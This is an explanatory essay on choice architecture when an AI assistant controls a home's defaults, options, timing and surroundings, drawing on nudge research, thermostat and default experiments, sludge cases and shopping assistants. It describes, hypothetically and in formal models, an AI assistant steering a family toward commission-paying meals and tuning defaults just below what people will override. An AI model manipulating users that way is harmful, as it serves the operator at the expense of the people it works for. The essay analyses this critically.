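# Choice architecture when an AI controls both the options and the physical surroundings

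## What choice architecture is, and what it means for an AI to control a whole environment

Choice architecture is the arrangement of a decision, including what happens if a person does nothing, which options they see and in what order, how much effort each option takes, when the question comes up, and what the surroundings are like. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which calls whoever does the arranging a "choice architect". In one of their examples, retold in *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016), a cafeteria's managers put the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Customers can still take the cake, but more of them will tend to take the fruit. The managers cannot avoid having some influence on what customers choose, since something has to be at the front of the counter.

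Thaler and Sunstein call the position of the fruit a nudge, meaning a feature of the arrangement that predictably shifts what people do without banning any option or changing its price much. Their full definition, quoted in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022), also requires that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". Taking the cake off the menu would be a ban, and doubling its price would change the incentives, so neither is a nudge.

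A default is what happens if the person does nothing. For example, an office printer might print on both sides of the paper unless someone changes the setting, and most people leave the setting alone. The best-known case is organ donation. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a finding that around 98 to 99% of people end up as donors in several European countries where people are donors unless they object. They describe these people as choosing to donate, but many of them presumably did nothing. Defaults are powerful because they take effect without any action, so a high donor rate is weak evidence of what people would have picked if someone had asked them.

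Sludge is effort or delay that makes it hard for people to get what they want. A gym creates sludge when it sells memberships online in two minutes but accepts cancellations only by letter. Members are still free to leave, but leaving takes more effort than joining.

### From the speed hump to the hypernudge

The fruit on the counter is in the same place for every customer, all day. Yeung, a legal scholar, wanted a name for influence that adapts to each person and moment, and she explained it by comparing a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, since a driver can put up with the jolt and take the hump at full speed, or drive past a suggested turn. But the hump slows an ambulance as much as a commuter, while Google Maps responds to an ignored suggestion by working out a new one from the car's current location and live traffic data.

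Yeung's word for nudging that is personal to the individual and continuously updated from data is "hypernudge". She describes three directions in which the updating runs:

- The system adjusts a person's choices in response to that person's own behaviour and to changes in the wider environment.
- Data about the person flow back to the choice architect, who can store them and put them to other uses.
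- Trends across the whole population of users change what each individual gets.

The first is a closed loop, in which a system acts, observes the response and adjusts its next action. The third means a newcomer's choices can depend on the habits of strangers from the first day. Yeung also stresses scale. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

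Mills accepts much of this but thinks the concept needs a narrower definition. He doubts that a speed hump is a nudge, because ignoring it can damage the car. More usefully, he argues that personalisation alone does not make a hypernudge. His example is a programme that texted American high school students about their applications for financial aid. A short computer script checked each student's progress, and the programme texted them a reminder to start, to finish or to gather the remaining documents. The messages were personal and responded to behaviour, but they went out at fixed intervals and drew on one fact about each student. Google Maps, by contrast, responds within moments and draws on many sources. Mills therefore reserves the term for a "system of nudges" that keeps changing over time and in response to feedback.

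Yeung's account concerns what she calls the "informational choice context", such as search results, news feeds and suggested routes. But if a hypernudge is a system of several nudges, as Mills defines it, they need not all be on a screen, and a lamp or thermostat could deliver one of them. This is an inference from the definition, since the standard examples in both papers are digital services.

### Handing the arrangement to a machine

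Mills and Sætra argue that a machine can do the choice architect's job, and they call such a machine an autonomous choice architect. They reduce the job to selection. The architect selects a means of influence, such as a default, a remark about what other people do or a particular wording, and then selects which option to steer people towards. Each time, the architect takes the design that seems most likely to achieve a goal fixed in advance. Mills and Sætra base their conclusion on the close similarity between this job and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition of intelligence as the selection of actions that one expects to achieve one's objectives.

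Their main example is the Facebook news feed, which in the figures they cite picked about 300 posts a day for the average user out of roughly 1,500 candidates. The feed didn't ban any posts, since users could still find the omitted ones on their friends' pages. No team of people could have made the selection in the time the app takes to load.

Let D be the set of available designs, x what the system has recorded about the person and the moment, and V the goal. The autonomous choice architect picks the design in D that gives the highest expected value of V, given x. With the fruit on the counter, x is empty and everyone gets the same design. With a hypernudge, the system updates x after every response. An AI that runs a whole home has a larger D, because it can also warm the room, dim a lamp or wait twenty minutes before asking a question.

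A larger D or a richer x does not improve V. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave people better off as judged by themselves. For descriptive purposes, Mills and Sætra set that test aside and call a design effective if a large share of people choose the option the architect is encouraging. Their example is a vendor who nudges a customer towards a profitable product that the customer will not especially enjoy. The same system can serve the customer's welfare or the vendor's profit, depending on the operator, meaning the company, person or body whose goal the system is set to pursue. Mills and Sætra hold that responsibility stays with the people behind the system.

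One part of their account is out of date. In 2022 they assumed that humans would invent new nudges and the machine would select from known techniques. According to an Amazon feature page (2025, last revised in July 2026), its assistant Alexa+ can generate product comparisons and a shopping guide for an individual customer. Software that writes the comparison itself no longer has to choose from designs that people prepared beforehand.

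### Four kinds of control

A system that runs a home, a shop or a venue can have four kinds of power. It can set defaults. It can prepare the options by deciding which of all the existing options a person is shown or told about (the option set). It can choose the timing of a question or an offer. And it can do the staging, which covers the light, sound, temperature and layout around a person and the objects within reach. Joint control means that one system holds all four powers.

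In a hypothetical example, a household assistant orders the food, sets the heating and lights, and decides when to ask about dinner. The company that operates it earns a commission on every delivered meal. On a cold Tuesday, the assistant has scheduled a delivery of the usual curry, which will go ahead unless someone cancels. It raises the subject at half past five, when the first person home is hungry and standing in a kitchen the assistant has already warmed and lit, and it mentions two alternatives.

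Yeung separates automated decisions, which a machine makes itself, from decision guidance, in which a machine makes suggestions and a person decides. The household assistant did both within a few minutes when it turned up the heating without asking anyone and suggested the two alternatives. The curry falls between the two, because a person can decide about it, but the machine's decision stands if nobody speaks. Yeung wrote only about guidance, which was reasonable for search engines and news feeds. The two are harder to separate in a home, because a decision the machine has already made about the room becomes part of the setting in which it offers guidance about the food.

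### Interfaces and surroundings

A phone is an interface, and its owner can get away from its apps by putting it face down. To get away from the light and warmth of a kitchen, a person has to leave the room or perform an override, which means changing or cancelling what the system has set.

This makes it somewhat harder to meet the requirement that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. Physical settings are often easy to change, since a light switch is simpler to use than many subscription cancellation pages, and anyone who feels too warm can open a window. It is harder to notice that there is anything to avoid. People can recognise a suggestion on a screen, but nothing about a kitchen at 22 degrees shows them that the temperature was chosen to influence them. At a trade show in January 2026, Amazon (2026) presented its products as "ambient AI", available when people need them and otherwise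 able to "disappear into the background". This makes sense as a convenience, since few people want to have a conversation to use a lamp, but it also removes the cue by which a person might recognise an attempt at influence, if there were one.

Choice architecture has included physical surroundings from the start, but the cafeteria counter was a static arrangement. Google Maps is adaptive, though it works only on a screen. A room controlled by an AI could be both physical and adaptive, so neither example is a complete guide to its effects.

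People share rooms, so an AI can't tailor a room to each person the way Facebook can tailor a feed. A living room, for example, has only one temperature. Staging is therefore less precise than a personalised feed, at least when more than one person is at home. It also affects people who never agreed to it. According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once a customer switches a home to Gemini, the AI assistant in the company's speakers and displays, it is immediately available to everyone there, and the home cannot go back to the older Google Assistant. One member of the household makes that choice for everyone else, including lodgers and visiting relatives.

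### What home assistants can do in late 2026

Alexa+ comes closest to the household assistant. According to Amazon's feature page, it can control lights and other devices, order groceries from Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods Market, and order meals from Grubhub and Uber Eats. It draws on what customers have bought, watched and listened to, and it can remember, for example, that a customer's daughter is vegetarian. It also speaks without being prompted, for instance to suggest leaving early when traffic is heavy or to mention that a gift the customer wanted is on sale. All customers in the United States and Canada can use it, and several other countries have early access.

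The hardware has moved in the same direction. In October 2026, Amazon announced an Echo Dot speaker with a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats, and a version of its Echo Studio speaker whose camera can recognise a box of cereal and help the customer reorder it (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa* also describes a map of the home that shows every connected device in its actual place.

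Alexa+ also uses defaults. Gizmodo reported from a demonstration that when a customer asks for ingredients, the list starts from what they normally order, though they can change brands and quantities by voice or on the screen. Engadget's *Amazon is rolling out new shopping features for Alexa+* describes a display of household essentials that may be due for reordering. It also describes suggestions for extra items, such as batteries for a new toy, that appear before an order leaves the warehouse.

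How often the system acts first is harder to establish. In 2022 Amazon said that Alexa began more than 30% of smart home interactions without anyone speaking. That figure predates Alexa+ and includes routines, which customers can set up themselves, so an unknown share of these interactions are ones the customer scheduled, such as lamps turning on at a set time.

Google offers most of the same capabilities but divides them between products. Gemini for Home holds conversations, controls devices and keeps shopping lists. Alexander's (2026) *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home*, compiled for Google, includes asking for more heat on a chilly morning, lighting the living room in the colour of the ocean, and adding the ingredients for chicken piccata to a grocery list. It does not include buying the ingredients, and Google's help page does not list purchasing among the assistant's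 features either. Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, says both companies' assistants can shop online, which is true of Gemini more broadly. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that a new Task mode in the general Gemini assistant, which people reach by phone or email, can shop for groceries and pay through Google Pay, up to a spending cap set by the user. In one demonstration, Task mode traced a surprising electricity bill to a heat pump that was switching on at about four in the afternoon, when power was expensive.

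Alexa+ combines conversation, device control and purchasing in one assistant. Google offers all three but does not yet present them as a single household product. Alexa+ also has some version of each of the four kinds of control, but no known product uses all four together to steer people. Amazon presents the lights and the shopping as separate conveniences. The lights follow a request or a routine, and the grocery list follows past orders. Neither feature adjusts the lighting to influence what people order. But because both already run through one assistant, linking them would probably require new software and no new device.

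## Defaults and the effort of changing them

In the household example, the curry arrives and the kitchen stays warm unless somebody cancels the order or turns the heating down. How much the operator gains from these defaults depends on how often people leave them alone. Research on defaults offers three reasons why people do.

People tend to keep defaults partly because changing one means finding the control, thinking about the alternatives and then acting. They may also read the default as a recommendation from someone who knows what suits most customers. Finally, the default becomes the reference point against which people judge everything else. For example, a family with a curry on the way thinks of cancelling as going without curry, while a family with nothing on order thinks of the same curry as an expense.

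Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies of yes-or-no choices. That is large for a nudge; they cite an average of 0.23 standard deviations for healthy-eating nudges such as nutrition labels. The results varied a great deal. Ten of the 58 comparisons showed no significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake. Effects were larger in consumer decisions, which matters for an assistant that does the shopping.

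To explain the variation, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each of the three reasons. Defaults had more effect when they looked like advice or like the existing state of affairs. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies had set out to vary it, so this may be only weak evidence against theories based on effort. Real institutions do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

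### A model of when people override

Suppose that a person's ideal temperature is t and the system sets the room to d. The person's discomfort is k(t − d)², where k measures how much they mind being too hot or too cold. Because of the square, being two degrees out is four times as bad as being one degree out. Changing the setting costs an effort c, in the same units as the discomfort. The person overrides the default when

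k(t − d)² > c.

Suppose a person's discomfort is k times the square of the gap between the room temperature and their ideal, and changing the setting takes effort c. If k and c are both 1 and the ideal is 20°C, a default of 19 causes discomfort of 1, which is no greater than the effort, so the person leaves the setting alone. A default of 18 causes discomfort of 4, so the person resets the room to 20. An operator trying to save on heating therefore does better with a default of 19, since the person would override 18 and the operator would save nothing.

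A default holds as long as it lies within √(c/k) degrees of the person's ideal. For a default of 18 degrees to hold, c has to rise to 4, so doubling the shift requires quadrupling the effort of changing the default. An operator could add that effort through sludge, such as moving the control into a submenu or adding a confirmation screen.

People prefer different temperatures. Suppose the occupants of five one-person offices have ideal temperatures of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 degrees, with k and c still at 1.

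| Default | Where the five offices end up | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for everyone | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20.0 |
| 19 for everyone | 19, 19, 19, 19, 21 | 19.4 |
| 18 for everyone | 18, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 19.8 |
| One degree below each person's ideal | 18, 19, 19, 19, 20 | 19.0 |

The smaller cut still does better than the larger one, though neither delivers its full amount. The approach in the last row does best and produces no overrides. It requires a system that knows what temperature each person likes, which people reveal whenever they override the setting and choose their own.

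### Thermostats in offices and homes

The closest thing to a direct test was a randomised experiment in an OECD office building. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, changed the default thermostat setting during the heating season and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. A one-degree cut in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. According to the working paper of the same title, a one-degree cut lowered chosen settings more than a two-degree cut did. Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment responded less to the default, as one would expect if they found the control easier to use or cared more about the temperature.

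The table shows this pattern, but the data come from one building. Brown and colleagues attribute only 65% of the 0.38 degrees to the occupants' behaviour, and the statistical evidence for that part is modest (p = 0.044). The pattern could also have causes other than effort. A default two degrees below normal may look less like advice and more like a mistake, and occupants would then be more likely to change it even if doing so took no effort.

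The model also leaves out time. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* used records from 27,764 smart thermostats to estimate how soon people correct a temperature they dislike. On average, people made a correction of 2°F (about 1°C) after about 30 minutes and one of 8°F after about 15. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a dissertation on 1,400 single-occupant homes, gives the same two times and explains them by discomfort that accumulates until the person acts. The model could include this by multiplying the discomfort by the minutes a person has put up with it. But because discomfort in the model grows with the square of the temperature gap, a gap four times as large would then bring an override sixteen times as soon, and the observed override came only twice as soon. Either discomfort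 grows more slowly than the square of the gap, or people need some minutes to notice that a room is changing.

Electricity companies already rely on people tolerating small, short changes to their surroundings. In a demand response programme, the company pays customers or cuts their bills in return for using less power when the grid is under strain, and in some programmes it adjusts their thermostats itself. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response* reports that customers overrode 12.9% of these adjustments, which typically began at about three in the afternoon and lasted three hours. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* reports a rate of 35% in a different dataset. No single rate can be applied to other settings, because the rate varies with the length of the event, the outdoor temperature and how often the customer usually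 adjusts the thermostat.

People seem to accept small automated changes. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz and colleagues (2025) encouraged randomly chosen households to switch on a thermostat feature that cuts air conditioning during the most expensive hours of the afternoon. Homes got warmer than their occupants preferred, yet the occupants seldom overrode the feature. Blonz and colleagues conclude that people will accept a little discomfort to save money. That is plausible, especially since these households had switched the feature on. But people would also leave the setting alone if the discomfort bothered them less than the effort of changing it, whether or not they saved money. The customer is better off only under the first explanation, and a count of overrides can't distinguish between the two.

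### Easy overrides and expected savings

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, studied what happens when defaults are easy to override. They offered free smart thermostats to a random half of 1,385 volunteer households in California and tracked energy use over 18 months. Engineering models implied savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09% and gas use rose by an estimated 1.70%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

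The trial itself shows only that the savings did not appear. The likely reason is that households overrode the schedules they had programmed. The thermostats' logs show that these schedules were close to the temperatures the US Department of Energy recommends, but households overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually to get more heating or cooling. Among the Northern California households, those that programmed more settings than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, in line with what engineers had expected. However, households chose how much to program, so those that programmed more may have used less gas for other reasons, and Brandon and colleagues warn against reading this part of the analysis as causal.

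This case departs from the simple model because the households had set the defaults themselves, so nobody was steering them away from their ideal, and because that ideal changed. People coming in from the cold want a different temperature from the one that seemed reasonable when they planned the week. The thermostat's phone app also lowered c, the effort of changing the default, because people could adjust the heating without getting out of bed. Easy overrides kept people comfortable but probably eliminated the programme's savings, which gives an operator a motive to make overriding harder.

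There is another way to make a default hold, which is to do the work for people. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, ran a 17-month experiment with a Canadian electricity company that rewarded households for using less power during three-hour events. The timing of the events was random for each household. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In the manual group, people had to turn things down themselves.
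- In the "Tech" group, they could switch off heaters, water tanks and car chargers from an app.
- In the "Central" group, with the same equipment, the company turned the devices down automatically, and a household that objected could press a button in the app.

Households in the Central group cut their consumption by 26.3% during events, compared with 4.8% in the Tech group and 5.3% in the manual group. The Tech and Central groups had the same equipment, so the difference between them comes from what happened when people did nothing. Roughly doubling the rewards had no detectable effect.

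The Tech group's app reduced the work of walking round the house and turning things off to a few taps, yet it didn't help. Most of the effort therefore seems to lie in paying attention at all. On event days when people did not open the app, households in the Central group still cut their use by about 22%, compared with about 2% in the other groups. The households were volunteers, and only 42% of those invited to join the Central group ended up in it, so a company that imposed the same control on everyone might meet more resistance.

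### Defaults that nobody checks

Electricity prices are a harder test for the model, because people can't feel a tariff the way they feel a cold room. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment in which the public utility in Sacramento, California, introduced plans that charged more in the late afternoon. One plan charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, and slightly less than the standard rate the rest of the time. The utility randomly chose some households to invite onto a plan and others to enrol unless they declined.

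About 20% of the households invited to join the plan did so, even after two mailings, a door notice and a phone campaign. Of the households the utility enrolled automatically, over 95% were still on the plan when the new prices took effect, and about 90% remained at the end of the second summer.

If people were weighing losses against effort, households that stood to lose money would have left and those that stood to gain would have joined. Fowlie and colleagues estimated each household's gain or loss from its past electricity use and found almost no relationship with whether it joined or left. Of the households that opted out of the 75-cent plan, 48% would have saved money on it without changing their habits. An effort model fitted to the data gave implausibly large estimates of the effort of switching, which took a phone call, a text or an email.

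Inattention explains the choices better. Most households would have seen their monthly bill change by less than ten dollars, and working out whether it would rise or fall would have taken some time. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that an informed decision was worth $3 to $14 over two years to the average household, or up to about $31 on more generous assumptions, so ignoring the question was reasonable. The utility was well liked, though, so they can't rule out that customers trusted its choice and took the default as advice.

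The people who stayed by default still responded to the prices. They made up more than 70% of the sample, and on the twelve expensive afternoons they cut their electricity use by 0.24 kilowatt-hours per hour, compared with 0.66 for those who had actively joined. Their response grew in the second summer. A default can therefore change what people do long after they failed to choose.

In some settings, defaults work for reasons other than inattention. For *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly enrolled some employees in Afghanistan in a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution from the employer would have. After further experiments, they attributed this mostly to procrastination and the mental effort of comparing savings plans. In Sacramento, procrastination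 explained little, since people facing a deadline behaved much like people without one. It therefore seems sensible to treat c as the combined effort of, among other things, noticing that there is a choice, thinking about it and getting round to it, with a different mix in each setting.

People can feel only some of the defaults that a household assistant sets. If it keeps a bedroom at 15 degrees, someone will complain within the hour. Nobody feels it reorder a slightly more expensive brand of washing powder, or send dinner orders to the restaurant that pays it a higher commission. A family that loses 40 cents a week this way has even less reason to investigate than the customers in Sacramento had, though the losses across ten million homes would total about $200 million a year. As with the high organ donor rates, the fact that nobody overrides such defaults would be weak evidence that people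 are happy with them.

The losses may not fall evenly. Ghesla and colleagues (2019) cite research on electricity contracts in which households with lower incomes and less education were less likely to switch from their existing contract.

### Defaults that learn from overrides

A fixed default is based on a guess about a whole population. In the last row of the table, each person instead had their own default, set just within what they would tolerate. A system could find each person's limit by lowering the temperature a little at a time until they overrode it, then raising it slightly.

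Energy Shift, a service from the company Renew Home, already adjusts thermostats in people's homes, with the customer's comfort as a stated aim. Canary Media's *As utility costs rise, can ‘background’ smart thermostats offer relief?* describes the service as making frequent tweaks to millions of household thermostats. In Latitude Media's *The grid needs flexibility households can live with*, the company says it personalises the changes using weather, prices, grid conditions and learned patterns. Customers can override any adjustment by turning the dial, and the company treats this as feedback for later adjustments.

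A system designed to suit customers would learn from their overrides, but so would one designed to take as much as they will tolerate. Both would produce few overrides, but the first would move towards the customer's ideal temperature, while the second would settle one degree short of it indefinitely. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare the settings with what customers would choose if choosing took no effort.

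The operator can also reset the control to its default. If a person who prefers 20 could permanently change a default of 19, one unit of effort would save a unit of discomfort every evening, so the change would be worth making. If the system returns to 19 each night, the same effort saves only one evening's discomfort, and the person may never bother. In *Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment in university dormitories, more efficient heating settings cut the winter energy use and running costs of the rooms' heating units by about 28%, and restoring the default every week saved roughly another 9%. Residents felt neutral or mildly positive about the experiment, but some had kept the default because they did not believe they could change it, even though the control worked.

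### When the operator raises the effort

On 30 August 2022, some customers of the electricity company Xcel Energy in Colorado could not turn up their air conditioning. They belonged to a voluntary programme that let Xcel adjust their smart thermostats on hot days in return for a $100 credit on joining and $25 a year. The Independence Institute's *Smart Thermostats Are Looking Like Dumb Policy* summarises the bargain as customers paying less and Xcel keeping the grid more reliable. Customers could normally override an adjustment, but that afternoon the thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and customers could not change the setting. According to Denver7, a local television station, Xcel confirmed that the lockout affected about 22,000 customers, and some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

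Xcel explained that a power plant outage had coincided with hot weather, that it had not blocked overrides before in the programme's six years, and that customers had chosen to join. All of this may be true, and a short lockout is surely better than a blackout. Still, for six years customers had a default they could change, and Xcel made it mandatory without visiting their homes. The default met Thaler and Sunstein's condition that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid only for as long as Xcel allowed overrides. The same is true of any device whose override passes through the operator's software, because the operator can, in an afternoon, block a change that used to take almost no effort.

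Raising the effort of changing a default by a moderate amount is less conspicuous. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon had signed up many people without their informed consent and then made it hard for them to leave. The complaint said that joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six, over four pages with fifteen options, some of which led out of the cancellation process. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. According to internal documents that Business Insider described in 2022, cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon had introduced the process. Other changes at the time may have caused some of that drop.

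Cancelling takes six clicks and a minute or two, while an unwanted membership costs well over $100 a year. Anyone who compared the two would cancel. The process could keep only members who got distracted, misread a page or thought they had finished, which fits what Bailey and colleagues found about attention.

Amazon made Prime easier to cancel shortly before the lawsuit. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and a way of cancelling that is not difficult, costly or time-consuming. The FTC could show the court the web pages and count the buttons on them. A voice assistant might create the same friction by asking "are you sure?" in a slightly different way each time, or by offering to come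 back to the subject tomorrow, and a regulator would need recordings or logs to prove it.

### Measuring the effort

Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* (2020) proposed that institutions regularly measure the friction they impose on people, much as they audit their accounts. The government of New South Wales in Australia has published a method for doing so. An auditor picks a task, such as cancelling a membership or claiming a benefit, and goes through it as a customer would. The auditor writes down every step and how long it takes, including time spent waiting, finding documents and repeating information, and uses records of where people give up to identify the most harmful steps. The auditor then judges which steps are worth keeping, because some friction is useful, such as having to confirm before a front door unlocks.

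In terms of the model, a sludge audit is an attempt to estimate c. Comparing the two directions of a task is particularly informative, since an operator that can enrol someone in one click has shown that one click is technically enough. No standard audit exists for a home that an AI runs, but one could reasonably include these questions:

- How long does it take to change a setting for tonight, and how long to change it for good?
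- What share of the people who try to change it succeed?
- Is the change still in force a week later?
- Does the override work when the internet connection or the operator's servers are down?
- Can a guest, a child or someone the microphone often misunderstands do it?

Timing how long people take to change a default misses part of the effort. The students in the dormitories would have needed a few seconds to turn the dial, so an auditor timing them would have recorded almost no sludge. Auditors therefore also have to ask people what they think they can change. The Sacramento experiment suggests a further check, comparing the people who keep a default with those who leave it. If those who keep it are no better suited to it than those who leave, they are probably keeping it through inattention.

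### Who in the household can override

So far c has depended only on the device, but in a shared home it also depends on who wants to change the setting. Brown and colleagues found no sign that offices with several occupants responded differently from offices with one, but those occupants had a thermostat in the office. In a smart home, the full set of controls may be in an app on one person's phone.

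*Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) drew on interviews and repeated short surveys with 18 people who lived with others in smart homes. The person who installed the devices afterwards had an outsized role in choosing what to buy, controlling the devices and repairing them. Most participants had brought in the devices themselves, and Geeng and Roesner suggest that this may explain why they voiced few privacy worries about the people they lived with. In *"We Just Use What They Give Us"* (2021), Koshy and colleagues studied the other residents, whom they call "passenger users".

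A passenger can often make everyday adjustments, like asking for more light, but changing the default may take an account, a password or a permission that only the installer can grant. This also affects what an assistant learns from overrides. The person with the app on their phone overrides more often because it takes less effort, so the system gets more evidence about that person's preferences and may drift towards them. If one partner likes 19 degrees and has the app, and the other likes 22 and doesn't, the records will look like those of a household that likes 19. No study cited here has measured this effect, but it follows whenever overriding is easier for one person than another and the system's learning rule counts corrections.

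Unequal control becomes dangerous when one partner is abusive. In 2018, Nellie Bowles of the *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 people about connected devices and domestic abuse, including victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner turned off without her touching it. Another found that her front-door code changed every day. A third kept hearing the doorbell ring when nobody was there. The abuser had typically set up the devices and held the passwords, and some kept using the devices after moving out. The interviews illustrate how such abuse works but can't establish how common it is.

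For these women, the override was probably easy to use, but somebody else controlled it. Disconnecting the devices was not always safe, because it could alert or anger the abuser and isolate the victim further. A wall control that anyone in the room could use without an account would have helped with the air conditioner. The lock is a harder problem, because it has to admit some people and not others, and the person who decides whom it admits may be the one the resident needs to keep out.

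## Preparing the options: what is offered, in what order, and what is left out

On the cold Tuesday in the household example, the assistant mentioned two alternatives to the curry. Several hundred other meals may have been available for delivery, and there was presumably something in the fridge. An assistant has to leave out nearly all of these options because nobody wants to listen to such a long list. But whoever decides what to leave out strongly influences what the family eats.

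### From everything available to a few options

A shopping assistant typically works in four steps. It retrieves candidates from a catalogue or the web, filters out those that fail some condition, ranks the rest, and describes the top few to the customer. The operator's interests can influence each step.

Retrieval usually removes the most options. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and to Google's AI services, three times each. The developer version of ChatGPT also lists the web pages its search returned, about 37 per question, of which the answer cited about three. The uncited pages may still have influenced the answer, so this is only a rough measure of what drops out. Commercial agreements also affect which pages an assistant can retrieve. For example, OpenAI's deal with the publisher Axel Springer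 makes articles from Politico and Business Insider available in ChatGPT. Similarly, an assistant that orders only through two delivery companies will never offer a restaurant that neither of them lists, even if it is next door.

Filters are often sensible. *What Makes Rufus Tick?* (2025), an analysis by the marketing agency Mars United Commerce, covers over 1,000 products that Amazon's shopping assistant, then called Rufus, recommended in response to about 300 prompts. None had a rating below four stars. Most customers would probably approve of such a filter, though it may exclude good products too new to have ratings. An operator could add a second condition, such as a minimum commission, and the answers would look much the same to the customer.

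Some evidence suggests that Amazon did not filter in favour of its own brand. The analytics company AMALYTIX examined more than 1,300 products that Rufus recommended in 2024, and PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that Amazon Basics made up 0.6% of them. However, 94.2% of the recommended products used Amazon's paid storage and delivery service. That could mean only that most popular products use it. Determining whether Rufus favoured those products would require the same figure for the products it did not recommend.

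Search engines and online shops have long sold influence over ranking through sponsored results. Amazon now sells influence in conversations too. According to Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026), advertisers in the United States can pay for prompts that appear beside products, some of which open a conversation with the assistant. Amazon's *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026) describes sponsored films and programmes that appear when someone asks Alexa+ on an Echo Show for something to watch. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) introduced ads that let people complete a purchase inside the ad.

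Finally, the assistant describes the options that remain. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Google's Gemini did so in 7%, and the AI summaries in Google Search in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product the "best" more often, in 73% of answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for the Search summaries. The audit shows that the same request can produce a personal endorsement or a list of possibilities, depending on how a company has built its assistant. It did not test whether commercial interests affected the picks.

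### What a shortlist does to the odds

Suppose that 50 products are equally good and a customer picks at random from those shown. If the page shows all 50, each has a 2% chance of being picked. If it shows a shortlist of five, each of those has a 20% chance and the other 45 have none.

We can account for position by giving each product a weight. A product's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of everything on the list. If first place doubles a product's weight from 1 to 2, and the other four products on the shortlist have a weight of 1 each, its chance is 2/(2 + 4), or about 33%. Getting onto the list multiplied its chance by ten, and moving to the top multiplied it by a further 1.7.

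Suppose the operator earns a commission on ten of the 50 products. It will earn a commission on 20% of sales if it draws up the shortlist at random, and on every sale if it fills the shortlist from those ten. Since the products are equally good, the customer loses nothing when it does the latter.

Products usually differ, so the customer does lose something, but the loss can be small. Suppose each product would give the customer a satisfaction score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the customer always recognises the best item on the list. On average, the best of 50 products scores 98, and the best of the ten that pay commission scores 91. By listing only those ten, the operator goes from earning commission on a fifth of sales to earning it on all of them, while the customer loses seven points. A customer who is 91% satisfied has little reason to complain, just as the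 office workers in the thermostat model had little reason to correct a room that was one degree too cold.

The figures of 50 and five come from a claim that Amazon's assistant replaces a page of about 50 search results with about five named products. PPC Land attributes the claim to an April 2026 analysis by Justin Leigh, chief executive of Workflow Labs. Leigh based the analysis on a review of other people's public research, so the claim is better treated as a rule of thumb than a measurement.

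Mars United Commerce compared the two directly by giving the same prompts to Rufus and to Amazon's ordinary search over two months. Only 22% of the products on the first page of search results also appeared in Rufus's results, and 36% of the products Rufus recommended were not on that page. The assistant was therefore selective, and it did more than shorten the search page. But the figures don't confirm the number five, since 22% of the products is 11 if a page holds 50. That may be because the agency pooled answers from several occasions and Rufus named different products each time.

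Amazon customers used to have to click an icon to use Rufus, its shopping assistant. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), Amazon replaced Rufus in May with Alexa for Shopping, which appears by default and answers some of the queries people type into the main search bar. Customers now get suggestions from an assistant they never chose to consult.

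### Why omissions are hard to notice

A shopper who scrolls down a long page may find a good product in thirtieth place and wonder why it is so low, but they can only notice that a product is missing if they already know about it. For example, a family that has never heard of the Ethiopian restaurant two streets away will not wonder why the assistant left it out.

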